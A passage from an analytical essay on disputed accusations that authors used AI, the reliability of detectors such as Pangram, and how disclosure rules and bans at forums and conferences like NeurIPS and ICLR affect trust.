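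An old draft might help settle this dispute. If a detector passed the file Ballard sent for editing but flagged the version that came back, the difference would support her account. No such comparison seems to be public. Publishers Weekly also reports criticism that Ballard had no chance to defend herself before the cancellation.

### A prize that relied on trust

The Commonwealth Short Story Prize is for unpublished fiction. In 2026, readers and five judges narrowed 7,806 entries to 200, then 25, then five regional winners, according to The Free Press (2026). The winning stories appeared in the literary magazine *Granta*. On 18 May, Ethan Mollick, an American academic who writes about AI, posted on Bluesky that the Caribbean winner looked like "a 100% AI generated story". The allegation spread quickly, according to Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026).

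Detectors disagreed about Nazir's story. The *Independent* ran it through Pangram, which labelled it AI-generated, but QuillBot's detector gave a zero per cent likelihood of machine authorship, according to *AI scandal engulfs prestigious short story prize*, Newswav's copy of the newspaper's report. Pangram's analysis picked out the phrase "damp earth, woodsmoke and the sour tang of fermenting cocoa" because it lists three things. Many novelists also list things in threes, so this explanation should add little weight to the score.

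*Granta*, which had no part in choosing the winners, asked Claude whether the story was AI-generated. Claude answered that a person almost certainly hadn't produced it unaided. Some models are much more reliable than others on this question, so Claude's answer doesn't settle the matter either.

Razmi Farook, director-general of the Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, said that every shortlisted writer had personally stated that they used no AI to help draft their story. In a statement quoted in TechYes' *Ai writing granta commonwealth prize* (2026), she said the prize "must operate on the principle of trust" until a sufficiently reliable way to detect AI exists. She was also concerned about putting writers' unpublished fiction through a detector without their consent. That is a good reason not to scan thousands of entries without asking, but a weaker reason not to scan winning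 stories that anybody could read in *Granta*.

On 22 May, Farook said that the foundation had reviewed the available evidence and had a duty to respect the independent judges' choices (Commonwealth Foundation, *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize*, 2026). A month later, the foundation announced a review of the winning stories and of how the prize deals with AI (Commonwealth Foundation, *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update*, 2026). It does not seem to have published the result. Of the five decision-makers, the foundation came closest to accepting a denial unless somebody could disprove it.

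### A denial that became narrower

Orélien, a Haitian-Canadian writer, won France's Prix du Roman Fnac for his debut novel about a teacher who flees gang violence in Haiti. In September, an X account named Balance ton Claude ran several passages through Pangram and announced that all of them came back "100 per cent AI". Orélien denied the allegation and attributed the book's images, repetitions and rhythms to Haitian and Caribbean tradition, Nwafor (2026) reports in *I didn’t use AI to write my novel*. Grasset, his French publisher, called the allegations "atrociously injurious" and defended the book's originality.

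That explanation is hard to test, because none of the detector studies described earlier gives a separate error rate for Haitian writing in French. Orélien also said he had drafted the novel in 2019, according to Entangled Text's *Prize-winning French novelist dropped from Goncourt list* (2026), a news page run by a company that sells AI writing tools. Fluent chatbots did not exist then, but no draft reliably dated to that year seems to have become public. The Prix Goncourt, France's best-known literary prize, removed the novel from its longlist that month while he was still preparing a dossier to show he had written it.

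On 13 October, Thélyson Orélien published a text calling the accusations slander and declaring that no machine had created any of the book's sentences, its meaning or its structure. He also admitted to plagiarising passages in a 2012 short story and a 2013 opinion piece. His Canadian publisher, Les Éditions du Boréal, confirmed the next day that it would keep selling the novel (Entangled Text, *Quebec publisher keeps Thélyson Orélien novel on sale*, 2026). Within a week, though, Orélien had stopped compiling his dossier (Entangled Text, *Quebec author drops effort to prove novel was not written*, 2026).

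Boréal dropped Thélyson Orélien on 21 October. It cited AI markers in the metadata of some of his working files and an external analysis that concluded he had used AI to write the novel. It also said he had repeatedly assured it that he had never used AI to create the book. The same day, Orélien told the newspaper *Libération* that he had used AI for "research" (Bossa, 2026, *Thélyson Orélien admet avoir utilisé l'IA pour ses recherches*). He said Boréal had warned him only minutes before it published its statement.

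His two statements don't necessarily contradict each other, since an author can ask a chatbot about life in a refugee camp and then write every sentence alone. But the admission is harder to reconcile with the broader assurance that Boréal says he gave. The metadata is also inconclusive, because a marker can show that a file had some contact with AI software but not which words the software supplied. Entangled Text's *Canadian publisher Boréal cuts ties with author* (2026) reports that Boréal acknowledged it could not establish exactly how he had used AI and that there might never be a definitive answer.

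Boréal could justify its decision without that answer, because showing that an assurance of no AI use was false requires only evidence of some AI use, which is much easier to find than evidence that AI wrote the novel. La Télé's *Thélyson Orélien a utilisé l’IA dans son roman, selon son éditeur* (2026) quotes Boréal's statement that it would neither reprint the novel nor publish Orélien's other books. Entangled Text reports that Rowohlt gave a similar reason for cancelling the German edition, saying that undisclosed AI use undermines authorship.

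### Two debuts that agents withdrew

Falade and Mertens had not yet published their novels, and in both cases an agent, whose job is normally to promote the author, took the decisive step. Falade, a Nigerian writer, had a two-book deal with Minotaur, an imprint of Macmillan in the United States, after an auction among 14 publishers. Reports of the deal's value range from "more than $2 million" to $2.5 million (Bransford, 2026, *$2.5 million book deal canceled over A.I. suspicions*). Film studios and foreign publishers were also interested.

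Falade's agents called the manuscript "incredible" in the email that withdrew it, according to People of Color in Tech's *$2M Book Deal for Black Author Falls Apart Over AI Use Allegations* (2026). Plagiarism Today's *Author Loses $2 Million Book Deal Over AI Allegations* (2026) quotes their stated reason, which was that they could no longer "authenticate how the manuscript fully evolved from origin to completion". This expresses doubt about how the book came to exist without accusing Falade of using AI, a claim that would be much harder to defend.

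Arts Lounge NYC's commentary *Artificial intelligence allegations* (2026) says that an editor had suggested checking the manuscript with detection software, and that the agency cut ties after a meeting on 29 July at which parts of Falade's account changed. His side of that meeting is harder to establish from public reports. A changing account is a fair reason for concern, but a writer under sudden pressure may also correct a date or remember a tool he had forgotten. Without knowing what changed, outsiders can't tell how serious it was.

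Mertens's case is much better documented because Kathleen Schmidt, a Substack writer, reposted the whole letter in which Mertens's agent, Sara O'Keefe, explained the decision to colleagues. When O'Keefe took Mertens on, she asked whether Mertens had used AI, and Mertens said "categorically that she had not". The agency's contract also forbids clients to use AI for anything beyond background research. For extra reassurance, O'Keefe ran parts of the novel through Grammarly's and Winston AI's detectors, and both labelled them human.

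In November, a British publisher told Mertens's agent, O'Keefe, that Pangram had indicated AI-generated text in the novel. Mertens showed O'Keefe 11 drafts and a notebook of character notes and plot plans. She said that she had used Grammarly for punctuation, grammar and formatting, but no LLM for her prose. O'Keefe nevertheless wrote that there was "a significant question-mark over the novel" and that she was ending the relationship "out of an abundance of caution". She suspended all negotiations and promised to unwind the deals already agreed. Entangled Text's *Agent pulls debut Wild Horse Country after a Pangram flag* (2026) lists a two-book deal with the German publisher Ullstein and offers from the Netherlands and Italy among the losses.

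Mertens has since publicly denied the allegation and says her drafts, handwritten notes and research show she wrote the book (The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book* (2026)). She is also taking legal advice, according to Entangled Text.

O'Keefe's letter gives neither Pangram's score nor the passages it flagged. It describes Pangram Pro as "more sophisticated" than the other two detectors, but Foster (2026), in *An AI Detector Cost a Debut Novelist Her Agent*, points out that Pro is probably just a paid plan with a larger word allowance. Foster does not claim to know whether Mertens used AI, but considers the evidence against her weaker than her defence. That comparison is difficult to judge while the flagged passages are secret. Pangram had a better record than most detectors in the tests described earlier, so two clean results from other products don't automatically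 outweigh its result. A scan of selected portions can also miss AI text elsewhere in a book.

The speed of the decision is easier to criticise. O'Keefe heard of the concern at nine in the morning and had dropped her client by the time she wrote her letter, apparently the same day. Eleven drafts of a novel could run to a million words, too many for anyone to compare properly in that time. But an agent who knew which passages Pangram had flagged could have traced those few pages from draft to draft.

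### How much doubt is enough

An agent has reasons to act before anything is certain. O'Keefe wrote that she could not represent work that was "AI generated or enhanced", and an agent who sells such a book risks losing the confidence of the publishers who buy from her. Suppose she thinks there is a probability *p* that the author's denial is false. If standing by an honest author is worth *G* to her, and standing by a dishonest one costs her *L*, she gains on average by standing by the author only when

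(1 − *p*)*G* > *pL*, or equivalently *p* < *G*/(*G* + *L*).

If an agent could lose nine times as much as she could gain by keeping a client, the risk is worth taking only when the chance that the client's denial is false is below 10 per cent. An agent who was 85 per cent confident that her client was honest could therefore still find it safer to drop the client. This calculation includes the client's own loss only if the agent chooses to count it.

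The real values of *G* and *L* are unknown, but Falade's case shows that *G* can be large. At the usual commission of 15 per cent, a $2 million deal would have earned his agents $300,000. They were willing to give that up, which suggests they took the doubts seriously, though they might have lost the money anyway if Minotaur had heard the same doubts and cancelled.

Publishers have another reason to be cautious, because readers may blame them for undisclosed AI text in a book. *Early Drafts and Process Notes Prove Little to Nothing* (Friedman, 2026) reports that some publishers no longer trust writers' denials at all. Public advice from Coral Hart, a romance author who uses AI openly, is likely to add to this distrust. Entangled Text reports that she told the *Guardian* she had written 370 novels with AI since 2025, and that she advises other authors not to disclose their use of it.

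None of these organisations had to show publicly even that an allegation was more likely true than false, the usual standard in a civil court. A contract may allow an agent or publisher to withdraw without proving anything, and a prize jury can generally choose whom to honour.

### Asking authors to prove a negative

Once a detector has flagged a book, the author has to show that no AI contributed to it, and no document can fully prove this. The Authors Guild opposes putting that burden on writers and considers no detector accurate enough for its own certificates. Its objection to the burden would still apply if detectors improved, because even a very accurate one will sometimes be wrong, and a writer who kept no drafts would then have little evidence to offer.

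Friedman thinks that drafts would often not help an author whose denial is challenged. A novelist could upload genuine notes and an unfinished manuscript to a chatbot, then ask it to repair a plot hole or improve the pacing. Good notes would make the chatbot more useful, so an author with a notebook full of plans could still have used AI heavily in the last few drafts. Friedman advises writers not to create records that they would not otherwise keep. She also suggests that early versions may have hurt Orélien, because Boréal found evidence of AI use in them.

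I think this is too pessimistic about drafts. Her example shows that the number of drafts proves little, but an editor might still learn something from when a flagged paragraph first appeared and how the author changed it. If the early files in Orélien's case did count against him, drafts can reveal something about how a book was produced, and could sometimes help an accused author too.

Literary agent Kate McKean describes a gentler response in *Are Agents Running Your Work Through Pangram?* (McKean, 2026). If she suspected a current client of using AI, she would reread the book several times and then talk to the client directly, without using a detector. She believes that time stamps and version histories from ordinary computer use already give writers the proof they need. Mertens's experience suggests otherwise, at least when the person deciding has little time or desire to read them.

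Friedman notes that no accused author seems to have gone to court, months after the first cases made headlines. Litigation is slow, and most writers can't afford it. An author who sued would also face discovery, in which each side can demand the other's relevant documents. That could expose years of private drafts and chatbot conversations, though it could also force a publisher to produce the full detector report. Friedman suspects that organisations with lawyers, such as the Authors Guild, might have taken up a case if they expected to win.

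No public finding seems to have cleared any of the five authors. An agent who has dropped a book has little reason to keep investigating it, and a publisher that later changed its mind would have to admit a costly mistake. Ballard said her mental health was at an all-time low. Even if new evidence supported one of these authors, the auction would be over and other publishers might remember only the accusation.

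### Suspicions that stay private

Most suspicions probably never become public disputes. McKean says that if she suspected AI in a manuscript from a writer she did not represent, she would reject it, even if she thought the book was great, because proving it is not her job. The writer might receive an ordinary rejection and never learn the reason. McKean also mentions a writer who did learn the reason, after an agent requested the full manuscript and ran it through Pangram. She thinks very few agents do this, but a writer rejected on instinct has even less to contest.

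When an editor asks an author about AI, believes the denial and publishes the book, reporters have no reason to write about it. The five cases became news because they involved a prize, a large sum of money or a book already on sale. They are therefore not a representative sample of denials, and we can't use the number of authors who lost something to estimate how many denials are false or how often publishers reject true ones.

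The same problem affects any comparison between groups of writers. Nazir won the Caribbean section of the Commonwealth prize, Falade is Nigerian and Orélien is Haitian-Canadian. Arts Lounge NYC (2026) describes the argument about race and due process that Falade's case prompted. These three writers' cases, out of five, are enough to justify asking whether editors and detectors treat unfamiliar styles unfairly. To answer that, researchers would need to know how many manuscripts publishers checked from each group, including those that passed.

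## How do disclosure rules change trust in online communities?

A publisher can decide about authors one at a time, but websites and conferences that receive thousands of contributions from strangers usually set one rule for everyone. Some ban AI text, others allow it if contributors disclose it, and some platforms add labels themselves. These rules change what readers assume about a post with no label, so they also affect people who never use AI.

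### Bans and the people who enforce them

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, banned answers written by ChatGPT in December 2022, within days of the chatbot's release. Volunteer moderators enforced the ban, using style, detectors and their own experience to identify these answers. In 2023 the company that runs the site told them to stop removing most posts on those grounds, because it believed they were suspending innocent users. Many moderators then went on strike for about two months. They and the company disagreed about how much evidence a moderator needs before removing an answer. Wikipedia's editors don't usually accept style alone as grounds for fast-track deletion.

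Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, had an unwritten ban on generated comments for years. Its moderator, who posts as dang, said that they had "never been allowed" but was reluctant to add this to the formal guidelines. The ban arguably followed from the existing rules, its boundaries were still unclear, and users were coping well without a written version. The site added a written ban on 11 March 2026, according to AIToolly (2026). The guidelines now read, "Don't post generated comments or AI-edited comments." Someone who has a chatbot tidy the grammar of their own comment therefore breaks the rule.

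To judge whether a comment is AI-generated, moderators usually have only the user's earlier posts and the comment itself, which is too short for a detector to assess reliably. In a discussion with dang, one user pointed out that people notice the comments that sound like a chatbot but not the ones in which an LLM helped unobtrusively, so the comments they notice may be a small minority of all AI-assisted ones. A moderator who judges by style will therefore mostly catch careless users.

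The same user wanted a rule against calling other people's comments "AI slop", because arguing about whether somebody used an LLM is more distracting than the comment itself. Hacker News already discourages users from publicly accusing one another of being bots or paid promoters, and asks them to email the moderators instead. A mistaken accusation does less damage to an innocent person's reputation when it is made privately.

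### Disclosure rules on forums

LessWrong, a forum for long posts about reasoning and AI, allows AI text if the author labels it. An April 2025 version of the policy let authors put AI-written material in a labelled section that readers could expand. This material did not have to meet the site's usual quality standards, provided the post made sense without it. Authors could also quote poor AI output to discuss it, if they labelled it as a quotation. The policy gave authors a practical reason to disclose, because a labelled transcript needed no editing. The labels also showed readers which words came from the AI, unlike a general statement at the end of a post. But the policy could do nothing about AI text that an author pasted in without a label.

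Undisclosed AI-generated text can easily escape notice. The Reddit forum r/changemyview, where people invite others to argue against their opinions, required users to disclose AI-generated comments. In 2025 its moderators announced that researchers from the University of Zurich had secretly posted AI-written comments there for months. The moderators learned of this from the researchers, not from their own checks or from users' complaints.

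Travis Lloyd and colleagues collected the rules of more than 300,000 subreddits for *AI Rules?*, a study presented in 2025. Most of the subreddits had no rule about AI, but the number with one had more than doubled in a year. Such rules were more common in large subreddits and in those about art or celebrities, and less common in those that offer social support. Many of the rules dealt with pictures instead of text, and the usual reasons for them were quality and authenticity.

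In an earlier study, Lloyd and colleagues interviewed 15 moderators whose subreddits restricted AI content. The moderators feared that it would lower the quality of posts, disrupt relationships between members and create more work than volunteers could handle. They had no reliable way to prove that a post was AI-generated, so they used rules of thumb that took a lot of time and often failed. Talking to members about what was acceptable helped limit the disruption. The study included only moderators who had chosen to restrict AI, so their views don't represent Reddit as a whole.

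### Labels that platforms apply

Social media companies can add labels even when users disclose nothing. According to *Unspectacular Feed*, TikTok and YouTube require uploaders to declare realistic AI-generated media, and they automatically label the output of their own AI tools. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, combines uploaders' declarations with technical signals in the file. These systems mainly cover pictures and video.

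Platform labels miss much AI-generated media. The same study describes an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in which researchers uploaded files with standard signals of AI origin. Only 61 per cent received a label. In a separate sample of deepfakes that experts had identified on sensitive subjects, 33 per cent had a platform label. Suppose 300 of 1,000 posts contain AI-generated media and a platform labels a third of those. AI-generated media would then be in 200 of the 900 unlabelled posts, or 22 per cent, compared with 30 per cent of all posts. A missing label would be slight evidence that a person made the post, but no evidence that its claims were true.

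### What labels do to everything else

Readers may nevertheless treat a missing label as a sign of truth. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues demonstrated this in a 2020 study of warnings on false news headlines and named it the implied truth effect. Some participants saw headlines with no warnings, while others saw warnings on some of the false ones. The warnings modestly lowered belief in the headlines that carried them, but participants who saw warnings rated the remaining headlines as more accurate than the other group did. Those who saw warnings seem to have assumed that somebody had checked the remaining headlines and found no problem.

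In a second experiment, the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified. The effect then disappeared and even slightly reversed, presumably because participants could see that a headline with no mark was unchecked. A forum could similarly use three labels: "AI used", "no AI used" and "not stated". But the forum would still have to decide whether to believe a "no AI used" label.

Unlike those warnings about accuracy, an AI label describes where content came from. The closest test with AI labels is an experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, summarised in *Unspectacular Feed*. Labels made participants less likely to believe false claims illustrated with AI-generated images, but more receptive to false claims illustrated with human-made images. They also made participants more sceptical of true claims illustrated with labelled AI images. Participants used the label as a guide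 to truth, even though a false claim can be illustrated with a real photograph.

A different spillover affects text that people suspect is AI-generated. In three experiments published in 2019, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked people to judge how trustworthy Airbnb hosts seemed from their profiles. When participants believed that every profile came from the same kind of source, they trusted hosts about equally whether they thought that source was human or AI. When they believed that they were seeing a mixture, they trusted hosts less if the profile was labeled as AI-written or they suspected that it was. The researchers called this the Replicant Effect.

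If forums work the same way, a ban that everyone believes is being followed could remove the suspicion, because readers would think all the posts were human. A widely doubted ban could increase suspicion, because readers would think they were seeing an unlabeled mix of human and AI posts. They would then judge posts by style, and honest people who happened to write like a chatbot would lose trust. The experiments predate ChatGPT and used short profiles of strangers. On a forum where members have known one another for years, a person's reputation may matter much more than a suspicious phrase.

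### How much a label costs the labelled text

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) tested the direct effect of a label and one possible spillover. It showed 3,861 British adults a news article about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of their circumstances. For about half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and a statement that ChatGPT had generated it. The participants came from a random sample of the population, so the results are more representative than those of most labelling experiments.

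The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale. It also slightly reduced interest in learning more about the policy, but had no detectable effect on support for the policy or on general concern about online misinformation. A single label therefore doesn't seem to make people distrust everything they read online. But each participant saw only one article, so the experiment couldn't test whether unlabelled articles seem more credible when shown alongside labelled ones.

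The label had a smaller effect on perceived accuracy among the half of participants who had first read a short explanation of generative AI and its growing use in news. Wang and colleagues suggest that the explanation made AI use seem more normal. The survey took place in mid-2024, when 53 per cent of those asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI or weren't sure, so the penalty may have shrunk since then as people became used to the technology.

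A community that requires disclosure must also decide how much detail to ask for. The small study of news readers mentioned earlier, *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, found lower trust after a detailed disclosure but not after a one-line disclosure. Trust ratings fell for lifestyle articles but hardly changed for political ones. Participants said they would subscribe to the invented news outlet in 50 per cent of sessions without disclosure, 44 per cent with the one-line version and 28 per cent with the detailed one.

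Yet 22 of the 34 participants in the analysis preferred the detailed version. Readers who saw either disclosure also checked an article's source more often, although they said curiosity was their main reason. If disclosure is meant to help people judge a text, more checking is a good result even when subscriptions fall. Eight of the 11 people who preferred one line suggested a short notice that readers could open for more information, which would also suit a forum. But readers could easily miss a short notice on a busy web page, since the researchers excluded six other participants who didn't notice or read a disclosure even after being told to.

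### When readers have to guess

The experiments on the disclosure penalty mostly compared an admission of AI use with silence. Silence may reduce trust more when readers already suspect that everyone uses AI. *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 69 people who had some training in statistics or computer science, most of whom held or were studying for a doctorate. Participants read abstracts of machine-learning papers in three versions: the authors' original, an LLM's edit of it, and one an LLM wrote from the rest of the paper. The researchers told about half the participants which version they were reading and asked the others to guess.

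Participants who had to guess an abstract's source were right in 35 of 98 cases, about what random choice among three answers would produce. They thought an LLM had probably played some part in all three versions, including the human one. They also spent a lot of effort looking for clues. One thought a human-written abstract was the work of a non-native speaker, then decided that its structure might point to an LLM. Participants who knew the source commented more on whether the abstract gave enough evidence and explained the work well.

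The table gives the estimated trust in each version, on a scale from −2 to 2.

| Version | Source hidden | Source disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Human-written, LLM-edited | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| LLM-generated | 0.51 | 0.54 |

The last row doesn't support Akpinar and colleagues' conclusion that disclosure itself increased trust, even in LLM-generated abstracts. Trust in those abstracts was almost the same in both groups, although only the second figure was statistically distinguishable from zero. Trust appeared to increase in the human-written and edited versions. Disclosure may therefore help honest writers, including those who used an LLM only to edit, by ending readers' speculation.

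The participants had good reason to believe the labels because the researchers supplied them. An author's own statement might not have the same effect. The LLM was also a small model from 2024, and a newer one might have produced abstracts that readers trusted more.

### Detector-based rejections at NeurIPS

Academic conferences are also communities, and they can impose much heavier penalties than a forum can. In 2026 the NeurIPS conference required position paper submissions, which make arguments about the field, to be substantially human-written. Authors could use AI for copy-editing and in the underlying research, but they had to state how they had used it and confirm that they had followed the rule. The organisers explain in *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track* that AI prose can differ from what its authors meant, which leaves reviewers to do the checking.

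The chairs ran the submissions through Pangram, which divides a paper into passages and flags those with an estimated probability of AI text above 75 per cent. A paper's score is the share of passages flagged. With Pangram's usual passages of 250 to 350 words, 28.2 per cent of the papers scored 100 per cent. A long passage can be flagged even if a person wrote part of it, so the chairs repeated the analysis with passages of about 100 words. Only 2.2 per cent then scored 100 per cent. The shorter passages also made the detector less sensitive. Ten papers that ChatGPT had written entirely averaged 91 per cent instead of 100.

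The chairs combined these scores with other evidence.

| Score | Other evidence | Decision | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None needed | Rejected | 77 |
| 80% or more | An author had submitted several sole-authored papers, at least one scoring this high, or had another paper rejected | Rejected | 79 |
| 50% or more | The authors denied using AI or did not declare it | Rejected | 22 |
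| 80% to 90% | None | Asked for proof of compliance | 123 |

In total, NeurIPS rejected 178 papers, or 18.4 per cent of submissions, without review and normally without a right of appeal. For the other 123 papers, authors had until 15 June to provide a version history identifying a draft from before the AI edits, another from just after them, and the final paper. They also had to show that the AI had added no new substance and that people had checked its changes. The chairs published their account before the deadline, so it doesn't show how many authors succeeded.

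The third row gives authors a reason to disclose. If two papers both scored 60 per cent, the one whose authors admitted some AI use would go on to review, but the one whose authors denied it would not. But the same threshold penalises honest authors whom the detector wrongly flags, because a truthful denial makes rejection more likely. It also treats someone who forgot to fill in the declaration like someone who lied.

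Such mistakes are probably rare. None of 159 papers from a related conference in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, scored 50 per cent or more with the usual passage length, though a true error rate of up to about 2 per cent could still produce that result. The chairs also had GPT-5.5 proofread, edit or rewrite ten short passages from those papers. Pangram flagged none of the passages where the AI use was permitted, but flagged ones where it was clearly forbidden. Ten passages are too few to rule out occasional errors on permitted editing, but a paper would be wrongly rejected only if Pangram made errors on most of its passages.

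The second row is harder to defend. An author's other rejected paper could turn a request for evidence into a final rejection, and co-authors who had no part in that paper would also lose their work. A pattern across several submissions is relevant evidence, but it would have been fairer to let these authors show their drafts too.

### Who deserves to be rejected

Even a perfect detector might reject the wrong people if reviewers care more about ideas than wording. Jessica (2026), in *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?*, sets out the problem with three types of author. Type A authors have their own ideas and do much of the writing. Type B authors let AI do most of both. Type C authors have their own ideas but get AI to write them up. A good detector flags types B and C about equally and almost never flags type A. If *b* and *c* are the shares of authors of types B and C, the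 probability that a flagged paper comes from type B is roughly

*b* / (*b* + *c*).

Let *F* be the harm from rejecting an acceptable paper and *M* the harm from letting an unacceptable one through. Rejecting papers on the flag alone makes sense only when that probability is greater than

*F* / (*F* + *M*).

Suppose that 40 per cent of authors are type B and 20 per cent are type C, and that a wrongful rejection is twice as bad as a wrongful pass. Both expressions then equal two-thirds, so rejecting and passing the paper are equally good choices. If type C rises to 25 per cent and type A falls by the same amount, the probability drops to 62 per cent and the conference shouldn't reject on the flag alone. It also shouldn't if a wrongful rejection is three times as bad, since the threshold rises to 75 per cent. Jessica stresses that these shares are guesses. The detector's tiny false positive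 rate hardly affects the answer, which depends mainly on how many people use AI to express their own ideas.

The NeurIPS chairs could reply that their rule forbade type C authors to work this way, and that reviewers can't tell them from type B authors. That justifies enforcing a rule that authors had agreed to, but it doesn't necessarily justify having the rule. The rule burdens people who have good ideas but find writing difficult, perhaps because English is not their first language. A disclosure that led to closer checking would be kinder to them than a ban.

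Jessica also warns that authors may put effort into avoiding dashes and other supposed signs of AI, which doesn't improve the research. One commenter compared detectors to a protection racket, because authors might pay to scan their work before someone else does. Another suggested returning a flagged paper privately for a rewrite, to avoid public shaming. Jessica nevertheless thinks the flood of questionable papers is currently a bigger threat to science than discouraging people from writing with AI. That seems reasonable for a conference with too few reviewers, but much less so for a forum where readers can skip a bad post.

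### Penalties for undisclosed use at ICLR

ICLR's 2026 rule on disclosing LLM use covered reviewers as well as authors. Under the original policy, ICLR could reject the papers of anyone who broke the rule. In November 2025 the organisers announced that they would reject papers with extensive undisclosed LLM use, according to *ICLR 2026 Response to LLM-Generated Papers and Reviews*. They would use detectors only to choose papers for closer inspection, and would act only if a senior reviewer found concrete evidence such as false claims or invented references.

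In their retrospective, the ICLR (2026) organisers describe how software compared the references in each paper with databases and web searches. The software made many mistakes, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English, so at least three people checked every paper with a flagged reference. ICLR rejected every paper with a confirmed invented reference and let authors appeal against errors. It rejected 779 of 19,525 submissions without review for violations of all kinds, and the organisers don't give a separate figure for references.

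This procedure protected innocent authors better than a detector score alone, because anyone can check whether a publication exists. But it mostly punished carelessness, since an author who secretly had an LLM write a whole paper could probably have escaped by checking every reference. An author who disclosed AI use but missed an invented reference would still have been penalised. The threat of a penalty may have encouraged disclosure, but the organisers could do little to check whether a disclosure was complete.

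The organisers treated reviews more leniently. Two detectors scanned more than 75,000 reviews, and the organisers told the area chairs, who oversee groups of papers, which ones both detectors had labelled as entirely AI-generated. The chairs could take this into account when judging a review's quality. Reviewers who repeatedly write low-quality reviews will lose their place in future years. Pangram separately classed 21 per cent of the reviews as fully AI-generated, so automatically punishing every flagged reviewer would have affected a large part of the community.

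For 2027, ICLR has made the AI statement a compulsory section of every paper. Its *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires authors to disclose AI help with hypotheses, proofs, experimental design and translation, among other tasks. It only recommends disclosing that an LLM drafted or edited parts of the paper, so authors can comply fully without telling readers that an LLM wrote their prose. These priorities are fairly close to those of the computer scientists in Mohapatra and Pruthi's survey.

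The policy's sample statement includes a sentence where authors list the tasks they did *not* use AI for. Many authors will presumably copy it, as some did with a similar paragraph in 2026, and ICLR still has no routine way to check such claims. The form should at least reduce accidental omissions, because authors will see each task listed.

### Do the rules help?

Disclosure rules are most useful to people who want to be honest but don't know what a community expects. They let a type C author explain how the paper came about, and they may spare other writers some suspicion. But when nobody can detect a missing label, people who disclose face the personal consequences of admitting AI use, while those who hide it may even gain credibility because other people's work is labeled. Missing labels have also been unreliable in open-source projects, where they often meant only that a contributor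 did not know or follow the rule.

A ban avoids that unfairness, but it gives members a reason to look for offenders. Whether a ban is worth it depends on what the community is for. People use Hacker News to talk to other people, so even a fluent and accurate comment from a chatbot defeats the purpose. Readers of a research paper mainly need its results to be right, and invented references matter more to them than polished sentences. For papers, I think ICLR's approach is better than a broad ban, even though it reveals less about who used AI.

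None of the studies above measured trust in a community before and after it adopted a rule. The closest evidence is NeurIPS's comparison of two years of submissions. In the position paper track, the share of papers scoring 100 per cent on Pangram rose from 8.2 per cent in 2025 to 28.2 per cent in 2026, the year of the new restriction. In the track for evaluations and datasets, which had a different AI policy, the share in a sample of papers rose from 0.4 to 2.1 per cent. The restriction didn't stop AI writing, but use was growing quickly everywhere and might have grown more without it. He and Bu's comparison of journals also found no sign that a policy slowed AI writing.

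Those figures measure AI use, and trust could move in the other direction. Members might feel reassured by a rule that few people follow, or become more suspicious after a successful crackdown reveals how common AI text was. ICML's randomised comparison of two policies doesn't settle this either, because it covered the reviews but not whether authors trusted them. Reddit may be the best place to test this. Its subreddits adopted their rules at different times, so researchers could compare how often members accused one another of using AI before and after each change, using similar subreddits without a rule as controls.
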